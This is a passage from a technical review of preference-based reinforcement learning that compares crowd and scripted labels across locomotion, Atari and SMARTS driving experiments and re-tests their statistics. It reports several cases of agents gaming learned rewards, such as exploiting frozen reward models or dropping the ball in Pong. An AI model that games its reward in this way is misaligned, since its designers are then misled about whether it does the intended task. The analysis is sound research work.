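The weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment, and the reward $\hat r_t$ can depend on earlier steps as well as the current one. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current state and action, the model reduces to the standard Bradley–Terry model. After Kim and colleagues fitted the model to human labels from an ant maze, the weights rose sharply when the ant turned towards the target and when it flipped over.

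These spikes hint at what the labellers paid attention to, but don't measure it. The labels mainly constrain the product of weight and reward, so an ordinary reward with a high weight can fit them about as well as an extreme reward with an ordinary weight. The same model also did well with scripted labels, which weight every step equally, so its good results with human labels don't show that people weight steps unequally.

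Scripts can use unequal weights too. The short-sighted teacher in *B-Pref* gives later steps more weight, but this could change its choice in the hopper example only if the reward drops in those steps. The robot may still be moving forward quickly and collecting its bonus while it topples. If its speed stays at 2.5 in those last steps, the teacher still prefers clip A with any set of weights.

It is not obvious that a script should copy workers' habit of judging a clip mainly by the moments they remember. The last half second does matter more than the rest of the clip when a hopper falls, but a worker who remembers mainly a harmless wobble may give a worse label than a script that sums the clip's rewards.

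The claim that people's labels depend on earlier steps is easier to defend. Kim and colleagues used 300 human comparisons to train a hopper online to do double backflips. A single frame doesn't show whether the robot is in its first or second rotation, but a person watching the clip can count. The agent did not learn the trick when its reward model used only the current step. A script could also count rotations if its programmer had thought to include them.

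### Qualities missing from the reward

The hopper and walker rewards have no terms for limping or slipping. A programmer could add some of this, for example by penalizing a tilted torso or the use of only one leg, but other qualities, such as "humanness", have no obvious formula. In one dataset from *Uni-RLHF*, workers compared clips of a walker on humanness, speed, stride, leg preference and torso height. Yuan and colleagues trained a policy with an adjustable target for each attribute and recorded it at three levels of humanness. They then asked five people, who didn't know the settings, to pick the most and least human-like clips. All five correctly identified the most human-like clip, and four identified the least human-like one.

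The test was small, with three clips and five judges. Still, of the four explanations, this one gives the strongest reason to use human labels, because a programmer would have to work out what makes a walk look human before writing a script to score it. The test is less informative about the 29 datasets in the comparison with scripted labels, where workers judged progress towards a goal under written criteria. The criterion "walks abnormally" allowed some of this kind of judgment, but the rule for opening a door, which compares opening angles, allowed almost none.

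The script also uses information that the videos don't show. The locomotion rewards include a penalty for large control signals, so the script can calculate how much two clips differ in effort. Workers are also told to favour a robot that uses little energy, but they can see only how it moves, not how hard its motors are working, so they have to guess when effort is the main difference between the clips.

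### Priorities and sums

When a script compares sums, enough extra speed can make up for a fall, which the written criteria don't allow because they put posture first. A penalty for falling can bring the script's choices closer to those criteria. In the hopper example, any penalty above 100 makes the script pick B. If speeds lie between 0 and 4, one clip can lead another by at most 800 points over 200 steps, so a penalty above 800 would make a clip with a fall lose to every clip without one.

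In a reward used directly for training, a penalty that large might lead the policy to avoid falls by hardly moving. A script that only produces labels doesn't need the penalty. If exactly one clip ends in a fall, the script can pick the other, and otherwise it can pick the clip with the larger sum.

The reward model has to represent this rule as a sum of per-step rewards, whether a person or a program applied it. Suppose the robot in clip A moves fast for 180 steps and topples over the last 20, while the robot in clip B moves steadily throughout. For B to have the higher learned sum, A must lose more reward over the 20 toppling steps than it gains over the 180 fast ones, relative to B. The learned gain per fast step must therefore be less than a ninth of the learned loss per toppling step. The network can still learn that faster is better from pairs in which both robots stay up, but the pairs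 with falls limit how much better.

A script that followed the written criteria would help separate the value of the criteria from the value of human judgment. If its labels led to policies as good as those from crowd labels, paying people to apply the same criteria would add little. Most of the hopper rule would be easy to program, but "walks abnormally" is hard, so pairs that depend on it would be the best place to look for an advantage from human judgment.

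## Atari: a large gain in one game and small differences in most

An Atari game keeps score, so a program can label two clips by comparing the points scored in each. A person watching the same clips can also notice that a ball is about to slip past the paddle, or that one racing car is gaining on another. In online experiments, labels that reflected such cues helped agents in some games and misled them in others.

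### Human labels in online training

For each of seven games, Christiano and colleagues trained an agent on 5,500 human comparisons. Contractors played the game for five minutes, then compared clips of about 1.7 seconds, with a line or two of guidance on good and bad play. Other agents learned from labels that a script assigned by game score. In most games, the agents with human labels did about as well as agents with the same number of scripted labels, or slightly worse, and they often matched agents with 40% fewer scripted labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels were less effective because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another, or worked at such an uneven pace that many labels covered similar situations. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences in individual games could also be due to chance.

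Human labels did better than scripted ones in Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars. The learning algorithm, A3C, explores by trying moves at random and rarely passes a car that way, so it had trouble learning from either the true score or scripted labels. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, so the reward learned from their labels gave the agent credit before it had passed a car. That agent outscored the one trained on the true score.

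The advantage depended on the learner, though, and scripted labels were enough when the learner suited the game. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) replaced A3C with a version of DQN, an algorithm that picks moves by their estimated future reward. The DQN version scored about 1,600 in Enduro with 6,800 scripted labels, while they list a score of 0 for A3C with 5,500.

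### Four causes of failure

Ibarz and colleagues worked with nine games. Most of their agents started by imitating recordings of an expert human player and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, which a script or contractors made while the agent trained. They point out that a low game score can have four causes:

- The reward model fits the labels badly.
- The agent fails to find the behaviour that the learned reward favours.
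- The labeller makes mistakes.
- The labeller wants something other than points.

Mistakes and different goals arise only with human labels, so comparing human labels with scripted ones shows their combined effect. Ibarz and colleagues checked how well the learned reward fit the true score by plotting one against the other over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. With scripted labels, the two agreed reasonably well in most games, so a bad fit was rarely the problem. They also added errors to scripted labels at several rates to isolate the effect of mistakes. Their contractors got 5% to 10% of labels wrong, and errors at that rate had little effect in most games.

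Q\*bert shows that coarse labels can still work. The player hops around a pyramid and scores by changing the colour of its cubes. Over 25 steps, the reward model trained on human labels did not distinguish covering one cube from covering two, while the model trained on scripted labels did. Over 1,000 steps, both models tracked the score well, and the agents performed similarly. In the 2017 experiments, by contrast, the agent with human labels never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that short Q\*bert clips are hard to judge. The expert recordings may have made up for the coarse labels in the later study. They clearly helped in this game, where an agent with recordings and 1,100 scripted labels did better than one with 6,800 scripted labels and no recordings.

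In Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game with long stretches between points, scripted labels worked but human labels failed. The contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although dying does not lower the score, and the agent became passive. The game was also unusually sensitive to labelling mistakes, so both these mistakes and the marking down of deaths contributed to the failure. The contractors' dislike of deaths may have come from their instructions. The 2017 study's guide for labellers called a clip showing a death "definitely bad", and Ibarz and colleagues followed that study when instructing their contractors.

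Human labels also did clearly worse than scripted ones in Pong and Breakout, two games in which the player moves a paddle to return a ball. The contractors prioritized hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball, because the game restarts with an easy hit. Beamrider, a shooting game, was the only one of the nine in which human labels did better, probably because the contractors rewarded useful intermediate steps.

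Ibarz and colleagues also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three games, including Montezuma's Revenge, the agents learned to exploit flaws in the frozen reward model, so the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. When the reward model was still being trained, new comparisons could correct it, so exploitation persisted only with frozen models, which offline preference learning always uses.

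### Five games with a fixed dataset

Yuan and colleagues ran the offline comparison in Boxing, Breakout, Enduro, Pong and Q\*bert, using the medium recordings and 2,000 labelled pairs per game. Each clip has 40 steps, so the labelled clips cover at most 160,000 of the million recorded steps. The reward model is a small convolutional network. Its output has no limit, unlike that of the reward models for the robots, because a limit made training with images unstable.

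The offline learner is a version of CQL for environments with a fixed list of moves, such as Atari's joystick moves. Yuan and colleagues used the same CQL settings for all three reward sources and trained three agents with each source. The table gives the mean game score and standard deviation. The last column gives a test of the difference between scripted and crowd labels, calculated below from the published figures.

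| Game | Task reward (Oracle) | Scripted labels (ST) | Crowd labels (CS) | p-value, ST vs CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 | 0.80 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 | 0.04 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 | 0.78 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 | 0.96 |
| Q\*bert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 | 0.15 |

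Yuan and colleagues write that crowd labels "consistently outperformed" scripted ones and reached a level comparable to Oracle. The crowd mean is higher than the scripted mean in all five games, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the gap is less than a quarter of the larger standard deviation, so a few more runs could easily reverse it. In Breakout, the crowd mean is only 42% of the Oracle mean, which is hard to call comparable, although the three Oracle runs vary so much that this gap could also be due to chance.

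Human labels had an advantage in Enduro online but not on the fixed dataset. A likely reason is that the medium recordings already show cars overtaking, so the agent no longer has to discover it by chance. The workers were also told to prefer the clip with more scoring, as the script does. If the game's score counter was visible in the clips, they could have settled many pairs by reading it. Both online studies blacked out the counter so that the reward model could not learn the score from it.

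### Testing the differences

The published means and standard deviations are enough for Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming that both groups vary by the same amount. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two kinds of label were equally good on average. With three runs per group, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar x_{CS} - \bar x_{ST}}{\sqrt{s_{CS}^2/3 + s_{ST}^2/3}}$$

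where $\bar x$ is the mean score and $s$ the standard deviation. For Breakout, this gives 30.5 / 6.26 = 4.87, and for Q\*bert, 3,131 / 1,390 = 2.25. With many runs, both values would be convincing. With three, the standard deviations are themselves rough estimates, and the test allows for this through the degrees of freedom:

$$\nu = \frac{\left(s_{CS}^2/3 + s_{ST}^2/3\right)^2}{\left(s_{CS}^2/3\right)^2/2 + \left(s_{ST}^2/3\right)^2/2}$$

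The result is about 2.0 for Breakout and 2.1 for Q\*bert, close to the minimum of 2, because one group accounts for almost all the variation in each game. The p-values are about 0.04 and 0.15. Breakout would meet the usual threshold of 0.05 if it were the only game in the study. But testing five games gives five chances of a lucky result, and the simplest correction multiplies each p-value by five, which raises Breakout's to about 0.2.

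The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that scores are normally distributed. Normality is doubtful for Breakout. Ibarz and colleagues found its scores especially noisy because they depend heavily on whether the agent discovers that it can tunnel through the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it. Scores would then form two clusters, one for agents that find the trick and one for agents that don't, which may also explain the Oracle runs' standard deviation of 42. The test also assumes that the published standard deviations were calculated with a divisor of n − 1. If they were calculated with n, as some software does, the p-values would be about 0.06 for Breakout and 0.2 for Q\*bert.

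A cruder comparison uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't assume they follow a bell curve. Among three runs, none can lie more than 1.15 standard deviations from the mean. The worst crowd run in Breakout must therefore have scored at least 21, and the best scripted run at most 4.2, so every crowd run beat every scripted run. There are 20 ways to assign three of the six runs to the crowd group, and in two of them one group has the three highest scores, so chance would produce a complete separation 10% of the time. That is the lowest probability this test can give with three runs per group.

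In Q\*bert, one bad scripted run could account for most of the gap. Scores of 5,500, 9,000 and 10,000, for example, would have nearly the published mean and standard deviation. The crowd runs varied less, but a standard deviation from three runs is too uncertain to show that crowd labels make training more reliable.

The strongest statistical argument for "consistently" is that the crowd mean is higher in all five games. If the labels made no difference, the probability of this would be 1/32, or about 3%. The probability that either set of labels would have the higher mean in all five games is twice that, or about 6%. This hints at a real tendency in favour of the crowd labels, but the calculation doesn't measure the size of the difference, and three of the five gaps are tiny.

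None of these tests shows how the results would change with another crowd, because each game has only one set of 2,000 crowd labels, which extra training runs would reuse. A replication would need new labels as well as more runs. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 of offline Atari agents trained on human preferences, so the published evidence for the offline setting still appears to come only from these five games from 2024.

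### Clips without points in Breakout

Breakout is the one game where the gap is too large to dismiss, and its scoring may explain why. The player scores only when the ball breaks a brick, which may not happen in a two-second clip. If neither clip in a pair contains any points, a script that counts points can't choose between them. If 60% of clips contained no points, 36% of randomly drawn pairs, or 720 out of 2,000, would be tied at zero. The true share could be higher or lower. Christiano and colleagues found such ties fairly common in games with sparse scoring, though never a large majority of the data.

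A worker can often still choose between two such clips. If the paddle is under the ball in one and the ball is falling past it in the other, the first is clearly better. A player who misses the ball loses a life but no points, so the miss affects the score only later, through bricks the player never gets to break. The regret model from the delivery-game experiments would also rank the first clip higher in a case like this. Workers were told to prefer more scoring, but that doesn't settle a pair without points, so they would have had to use their own sense of the game.

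How much the script lost depends on how it handled ties, which Yuan and colleagues do not state. In the 2017 experiments, the script labelled tied clips as equally good. Christiano and colleagues argue that the reward model can still learn a lot from such labels if they are not too common, for instance that drifting without scoring is worth the same wherever it happens. But if one clip shows a lost ball and the other a clean return, a tie label wrongly pulls their learned rewards together.

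The script may instead have picked one clip of a tied pair by default. Some work on offline preferences has no label for ties. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, assumes for simplicity that the second segment in each pair is at least as good as the first. If the clips appear in random order, a default favours each clip of a tied pair half of the time, so the average loss is the same as for a tie label. But each pair appears in only one order, and a network that can memorise a few hundred arbitrary labels may learn distinctions that do not exist. Recomputing the scores of the labelled clips would show how many ties there were and what the script did with them.

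The earlier Breakout result is a problem for the whole explanation. In the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, the script also compared points over clips of less than two seconds, and yet it beat the human labellers. An agent trained without expert recordings scored about 100 in Breakout from 6,800 scripted labels. Several differences might account for this:

- Their script subtracted a penalty at the end of an episode in every game except Pong. If one of two clips without points showed the end of a game, the penalty would break the tie in the right direction.
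- Their agent kept playing and received new comparisons, which could correct a misleading reward.
- The guide for human labellers in the 2017 study began its advice on Breakout with "hit the ball with the paddle". If the later contractors had the same guide, it would have encouraged the very habit that misled the agent. The workers in the offline study had instructions to prefer more scoring, and the text mentioned breaking through the wall.
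- An offline agent has less opportunity to exploit the easy hit after a restart, because it stays close to recordings of an agent that was playing for points.

Missing information also doesn't fully explain a score as low as 3.0, which means three broken bricks at most. With a reward that carried no useful information, CQL should have roughly imitated the recordings. These come from an agent with more than nine million steps of training, which had presumably learned to break more than three bricks. So the scripted reward probably had a worse flaw than omitting the lost balls, or else training failed for a reason largely unrelated to the labels.

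The learned reward may have been slightly negative at most steps, since neither crowd nor scripted comparisons determine its zero point. The agent would then have earned more reward by losing all its lives quickly, which would explain a score near zero. Christiano and colleagues prevented this problem by hiding the end of each game from the agent. If the three scripted runs shared one reward model, one bad fit could have ruined all three, which would also explain why their scores are so close together. CQL may also be the cause, since some of its policies collapsed in the locomotion experiments by Yuan and colleagues, with both scripted and crowd labels.

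An inexpensive experiment could narrow down the reason for the crowd's advantage. A second script could call two clips a tie if neither contains points or a lost ball, and otherwise subtract a few points for each lost ball. If an agent trained on its labels scored about 33, matching the agent trained on crowd labels, the crowd's advantage would come from one simple rule that the first script lacked. If agents still failed with several separately fitted reward models, the scripted labels would probably be missing something subtler that the workers noticed.

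Yuan and colleagues think people notice details that a simple reward leaves out. A lost ball in Breakout could be one of these, although it is not a very subtle one. This explanation fits Q\*bert less well, because in the online experiments on that game, human labels blurred fine distinctions that the script captured. If the crowd's higher mean in Q\*bert is real, fine detail within the clips is unlikely to be the reason.

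### Why both learned rewards did well in Pong

In Pong, agents trained on scripted labels averaged 18.5 and agents trained on crowd labels averaged 18.6, while agents trained directly on the score averaged 14.5. Human insight cannot explain the gain over training on the score, because scripted labels produced it too.

The learned reward may also have credited steps that usually lead to success, as in the 2017 robot experiments. In Pong, one such step could be a well-placed return, which can come long before the ball passes the opponent's paddle. The difference could also be due to chance, since Welch's test comparing Oracle with scripted labels gives a p-value of about 0.11.

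Pong also leaves little room for any advantage of crowd labels to show in the score. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so no agent can score above 21. Agents trained with scripted labels were already within 2.5 points of that limit.

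## Driving: ranked priorities against a weighted sum

In Breakout, a script that counts points may lack information that a worker can see. The driving script doesn't have this problem, because the simulator records every collision, lane change and metre of progress. The workers judged these events by a ranked list of priorities, while the script gave each event points and added them up.

### Three traffic scenarios

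Yuan and colleagues used SMARTS, a traffic simulator for reinforcement learning, and took three scenarios from a 2022 driving competition. The agent controls one car. It receives a route and decides ten times per simulated second whether to speed up, slow down or change lanes.

- **Cruise:** The car drives along a straight three-lane road, avoids other traffic and has to reach the end of a specified lane.
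- **Cut-in:** The road is the same, but other cars may change lanes in front of the agent or brake suddenly.
- **Left turn:** The car starts on a single-lane road, turns left across an intersection and has to reach the end of one lane of a two-lane road.

For each scenario, Yuan and colleagues trained two agents online. The first succeeded on 40% to 80% of its drives, and the second on at least 95%. Each dataset contains 800 drives by the first agent and 200 by the second.

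The task reward has eight parts:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Progress towards the goal | distance travelled in the step |
| Arriving at the goal | +20 |
| Ending the drive within 20 m of the goal | distance to the goal divided by 5, at most 10 |
| Collision | −40 |
| Leaving the road or lane, or driving the wrong way | −6 |
| Each step in the lane that leads to the goal | +0.3 |
| Each lane change | −1 |
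| Every step | −0.3 |

The near-goal bonus is probably misprinted. As printed, a car that stops 20 m short gets 4 points and one that stops 5 m short gets 1, although the stated purpose is to encourage cars to get close.

In the lane that leads to the goal, the lane reward and the time penalty cancel out, so a car that waits there neither gains nor loses points.

### The workers' criteria

For cruise and cut-in, the workers received these rules in order of priority:

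1. A car that reaches the goal beats one that doesn't, and a car that collides or goes out of bounds loses to one that doesn't.
2. If the average speeds differ by more than 3 m/s, the faster car wins.
3. A car that stays in the goal's lane beats one that doesn't.
4. If the cars spend about the same time in that lane and their speeds differ by less than 0.2 m/s, the worker may answer "equal".

The left-turn criteria have no lane rule. If the first rule doesn't decide the comparison, the worker chooses the faster car, but may answer "equal" if the speeds differ by less than 0.2 m/s.

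On uneventful clips from the straight road, the task reward gives nearly the same trade-off between speed and lane as the workers' second rule. Each clip lasts five seconds, or 50 steps, so staying in the right lane earns 50 × 0.3 = 15 points. If progress counts equally in every lane, a car in the wrong lane has to cover 15 m more to make up for this, which means driving 3 m/s faster, the same threshold as in the workers' rule. The script and the workers' criteria therefore differ mainly on clips in which something goes wrong.

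### A collision that outscores a wait

Suppose, as an illustration, that the simulator measures progress in metres and that two cars both stay in the right lane. In five seconds, car A covers 70 m and then hits the car in front. Car B covers only 10 m because it waits for the car in front to move. Their totals are:

- **Car A:** 70 + 15 − 15 − 40 = 30
- **Car B:** 10 + 15 − 15 = 10

The script picks A, the car that crashed. Under the written criteria B wins by the first rule, and its low speed doesn't matter.

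The script counts a collision as equal to losing 40 m of progress, so it picks the colliding car only if that car averaged more than 8 m/s faster over the five seconds. On a straight road, a careful driver can often avoid a crash by braking a little or changing lanes, without falling that far behind, but at an intersection the car may have to stop. If this difference matters for training, it should matter most in the left turn.

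The script deducts only 6 points for leaving the road. If the simulator applies the penalty once, a car that touches the edge of the road needs to be 1.2 m/s faster to win the script's comparison, although the written criteria rank going out of bounds equally with a collision.

### Success rates

Yuan and colleagues trained three policies with IQL for each source of reward. The table gives the mean share of successful drives and the spread across runs.

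| Scenario | Task reward (Oracle) | Scripted labels (ST) | Crowd labels (CS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.55 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.03 |
| Cut-in | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.81 ± 0.03 | 0.80 ± 0.03 |
| Left turn | 0.53 ± 0.03 | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0.70 ± 0.03 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that crowd labels are competitive with a carefully designed reward. This is true on average, where a gain of 0.17 in the left turn offsets losses of 0.09 in cruise and 0.05 in cut-in. Without the left turn, the task reward averages 0.78, crowd labels 0.71 and scripted labels 0.68.

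The left-turn result is fairly convincing. Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.002 for crowd labels against either alternative, which stays below 0.01 after correcting for testing three scenarios. The evidence is much stronger than for any of the Atari games, although it comes from one set of crowd labels. In cruise, crowd labels did better than scripted ones (p ≈ 0.05) and worse than the task reward (p ≈ 0.02). The differences in cut-in could easily be due to chance.

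It is less clear how much any of the rewards improved on the recordings. Given the two agents' success rates, between 51% and 84% of the recorded drives in each scenario should have been successful, and nearly all the results in the table fall within that range. A policy trained only to imitate the recordings would be a useful baseline, especially for the left turn. If it succeeded there about 70% of the time, the task reward and the scripted labels would have made the agent worse, and the crowd labels would have made little difference.

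### Speed, comfort and the car that waited

Yuan and colleagues also compared the speed and comfort of policies trained on the task reward and on crowd labels, but not on scripted labels. They measured discomfort as the sum of linear and angular jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), so lower values mean a smoother ride.

| Scenario | Speed, Oracle | Speed, CS | Jerk, Oracle | Jerk, CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
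| Cruise | 13.65 ± 0.03 | 12.61 ± 0.44 | 1.85 ± 0.08 | 1.84 ± 0.49 |
| Cut-in | 13.84 ± 0.05 | 13.90 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.23 | 0.86 ± 0.05 |
| Left turn | 9.75 ± 0.32 | 10.04 ± 0.16 | 7.10 ± 0.06 | 6.98 ± 0.26 |
| Average | 12.42 | 12.19 | 3.30 | 3.23 |

These figures give little support for their description of the crowd-trained policy as more conservative and more inclined to follow rules. The differences in jerk are all small compared with the spread between runs. The crowd-trained car was slower in cruise, where it succeeded less often, and slightly faster in the left turn, where it succeeded more often. Average speed is an imperfect measure of caution, though, because a car that crashes at the intersection never reaches the faster stretch of road after it.

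The better evidence is a video on Yuan and colleagues' project page that shows both policies in the same left turn. The car trained on the task reward brakes too late and hits the vehicle in front. The car trained on crowd labels stops until the vehicle moves, then completes the turn. This closely matches the invented example above, but the researchers chose this one case and don't report how many of the other failures were collisions of this kind.

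### Why summed driving rewards go wrong

Small collision penalties are common in driving research. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications and examined ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could compare the total reward for a drive that crashes halfway with the total for a car that stays parked. In seven of those nine, the drive that crashed earned more than the parked car.

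The other two favoured the parked car, so Knox and colleagues used a harder test. For each of the nine rewards, they calculated how often a car could crash before leaving it parked became the better choice. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver and still score better than if it stayed parked. One of the nine was for a racing game, where the drunk-driver standard doesn't really apply.

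The SMARTS reward came later, but it has the same flaw. A car parked in the right lane gets a total reward of zero, while one that stays in that lane and crashes halfway along a route of length D gets D/2 − 40, so crashing scores higher than parking on any route longer than 80 m. A car covers 80 m in six to eight seconds at the average speeds in the table, which are presumably in metres per second.

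One argument for mild penalties is that a large one can teach the agent to avoid it by hardly moving, as with the hopper's falls. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy or raising the penalty as the agent improves. The argument for mild penalties is weaker offline, where the recordings already contain competent driving and the agent doesn't explore.

The weights also tend to come from trial and error. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted a weighted sum until the agent drove acceptably. Weights chosen this way may suit only the algorithm and training time used to tune them. Yuan and colleagues write that their reward went through "a number of tweaks and iterations". If they tested those versions with online agents, the final weights may not suit an offline learner. *Reward (Mis)design* is from 2021, but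 *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still describes combining conflicting objectives as a major difficulty in driving rewards.

### Waiting and the discount factor

The script might mislabel a collision because the clips are short, but clip length can't explain why training directly on the task reward did equally badly in the left turn. Over a whole drive, a car that crashes also loses its remaining progress and the 20 points for arriving, so the sum should favour waiting.

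Discounting may be part of the answer. Suppose the car has 60 m left and covers 1 m per step, with a discount factor of 0.99, which is a common setting. If it drives on safely, the remaining rewards are worth about 56 points. If it first waits for five seconds, they are worth 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 times as much, or about 34. Now suppose that driving on causes an immediate crash with probability p. Its expected value is

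$$56(1 - p) - 40p = 56 - 96p$$

which equals 34 when p is about 0.23. An agent that maximised this return would accept a crash risk of up to 23% to avoid a five-second wait. Without discounting, the wait would cost nothing, so no crash risk would be worth taking.

The crowd-trained agents presumably used the same discount factor. This explanation holds only if the reward learned from crowd labels penalises collisions more heavily, relative to progress, than the task reward does. Yuan and colleagues could check this by comparing the learned rewards in the seconds before a crash with those during a wait.

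### The missing control

The researchers asked workers to judge clips first by arrival and collisions, and the benchmark scored the policies by success rate. The script labelled clips by a sum in which arrival counted only as much as 20 m of progress. The benchmark favours the crowd labels here because the researchers wrote the success measure into the workers' criteria, whereas in the D4RL comparison it favours labels computed from the task reward.

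Human perception probably added little in the left-turn scenario. The simulator records everything the criteria cover, and it measures speed better than a person can. A difference of 0.2 m/s amounts to one metre over five seconds, which is hard to judge from two sped-up videos. The crowd also agreed with the researchers' labels 98% of the time in this scenario, so the workers seem to have applied the criteria much as the researchers did.

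A script could apply the same ranking. It would first check which car reached the goal, then which car collided or left the road, and then compare speeds, with a tie for differences below 0.2 m/s. Yuan and colleagues did not run this control. With the same pairs, reward model and learner, its result would be easy to interpret:

- If the policies succeeded about 70% of the time, the ranking would account for the whole gain.
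- If they stayed near 52%, the workers must have noticed something that the written criteria leave out, such as a car approaching the intersection too fast in a clip that ends before the crash.

A second script could keep the weighted sum but raise the collision penalty to 150 points, more than any lead a car could build in five seconds at these speeds. If its labels worked as well as the ranking's, the original problem would be a badly chosen weight, and the ranking would just be an easy way to avoid it.

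A weighted sum can preserve a ranking of driving rules if each rule counts only as broken or unbroken. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. With four rules, two of them tied for last place, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. Breaking all three lower rules gives a penalty of 6, which is still less than the 8 for breaking the top one. The SMARTS reward, by contrast, adds points for every metre of progress, so a long enough distance outweighs any fixed penalty.

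Knox and colleagues make the related suggestion that if success means reaching the destination without colliding, adding up separate terms may be the wrong way to describe it. They compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, and they would rather use the second, although both make the same average progress. A reward of 1 for a safe arrival and 0 for anything else would distinguish the two, and training on it would be another useful baseline for SMARTS.

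### Ranked rules and human choices in recent work

*ScenicRules* measures how well a ranked script agrees with people's choices, but it trains no policy on the labels. Chang and colleagues wrote 19 rules, sorted them into groups and ranked the groups, with safety-critical rules at the top. They compared this ranking with an existing dataset of human choices between possible drives in 92 scenarios. They had to leave out the rules on progress and comfort because of limits in the dataset.

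The ranking matched the human choice in 80.9% of pairs. The median annotator agreed with the combined human judgment about 84% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. An earlier logistic regression, which combines its inputs in a weighted sum, reached 79.1% after training on human choices. This is some evidence that a weighted sum can do about as well as a ranking if its weights are learned from human choices.

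Some of the remaining disagreement was about responsibility. In one scenario, several pedestrians came close to the car, and the ranking favoured swerving to keep a safe distance. Most annotators preferred the car to stay on course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues could reproduce that preference by reordering the rules there, but they only learned that the order was wrong after people had labelled the drives.

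People and rules agreed much less in *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested EPDMS, a widely used score for planned drives of about four seconds. As *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains, EPDMS multiplies its safety terms, so a complete failure on any one of them makes the score zero. It averages terms such as progress and comfort, so these can offset one another. Although EPDMS already prioritizes safety, it matched the human choice in only 41.4% of 1,166 pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

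Song and colleagues deliberately collected pairs in which the score was likely to be wrong, so that figure does not describe ordinary driving. Both drives in each pair scored perfectly on the safety terms and could differ only in lane keeping and progress. In 503 pairs the drives differed only in progress, so EPDMS always favoured the one that got further. The annotator preferred the slower drive, recorded from a human driver, in 304 of them. In many of the other pairs, the human driver had drifted out of the lane for a good reason, such as passing a stopped vehicle.

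The labels are also less certain than one would expect from the number of pairs. One author labelled the whole test set, and Song and colleagues did not measure whether other people would agree. They had already discarded pairs that seemed too ambiguous, but *DriveJudge* (2026), which reuses the dataset, removed further ambiguous cases and kept 862 pairs.

Even so, these pairs suggest where human labels could be useful in driving. A ranked script can easily rate a crash as worse than a wait, but it has more trouble when both drives are safe and the better one depends on why the car slowed down or left its lane. The left-turn criteria in SMARTS avoid this difficulty by always favouring the faster car, so the experiment could not show whether the workers would judge such cases better than a script.

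## Locomotion, mazes and robot hands: the result depends on the reward model and the learner

The Atari and driving experiments used each set of labels with a single offline learner. For the D4RL tasks, Yuan and colleagues used every set with two kinds of reward model and three learners (IQL, CQL and TD3BC), giving six comparisons of crowd and scripted labels on the same recordings for each dataset. In most datasets, the crowd labels did better in no more than three of the six, and changing the reward model or learner often reversed the order. If the workers had noticed something important that the script missed, their labels should have done better in most of the six comparisons.

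### The small network and Preference Transformer

The simpler reward model is a network with three layers of 256 units. It scores each step on its own and adds up the scores over a clip.

The other is Preference Transformer, which Kim and colleagues designed with human labels in mind. A transformer is a neural network in which each position of a sequence can draw on information from other positions. This one first reads the clip from beginning to end, so its output at step $t$ reflects only the steps so far. From that output it computes a reward $\hat r_t$ and two vectors, a query $q_t$ and a key $k_t$. The weight of step $t$ depends on how well its key matches the queries of all $H$ steps in the clip:

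$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_t)}{\sum_{t'=1}^{H}\exp(q_i \cdot k_{t'})}$$

Each query divides a total of 1 among the steps, and $w_t$ is the average share that step $t$ receives. The predicted preference has the Bradley–Terry form, with weighted sums in place of plain ones:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t w^0_t\, \hat r^0_t\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t\right)}$$

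The weights in a clip add up to 1, so the weighted sum is an average in which some moments count more than others. This could suit people who judge a clip mainly by its most striking moment. In the earlier example, a hopper moves fast for 180 steps, topples during the last 20 and loses to a steadier one. A plain sum can fit this label only if the learned gain per fast step is less than a ninth of the learned loss per toppling step. If the transformer puts half of the total weight on the last 20 steps, the gain only has to be smaller than the loss, so the model can fit the label without reducing the reward for speed to almost nothing.

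However, both research teams use the weights $w_t$ only to predict labels. Once the model is fitted, they discard the weights and pass $\hat r_t$ to the offline learner. Suppose the learned gain per fast step is 1 and the loss per toppling step is 1.5. The weighted averages favour the steady hopper, as the worker did. But the unweighted rewards put the hopper that fell ahead by 180 − 30 = 150 points. The hopper that fell also loses any reward it could have collected afterwards, which may restore the right order. Still, if the weights explain much of a person's choice, the learner is trained without that information.

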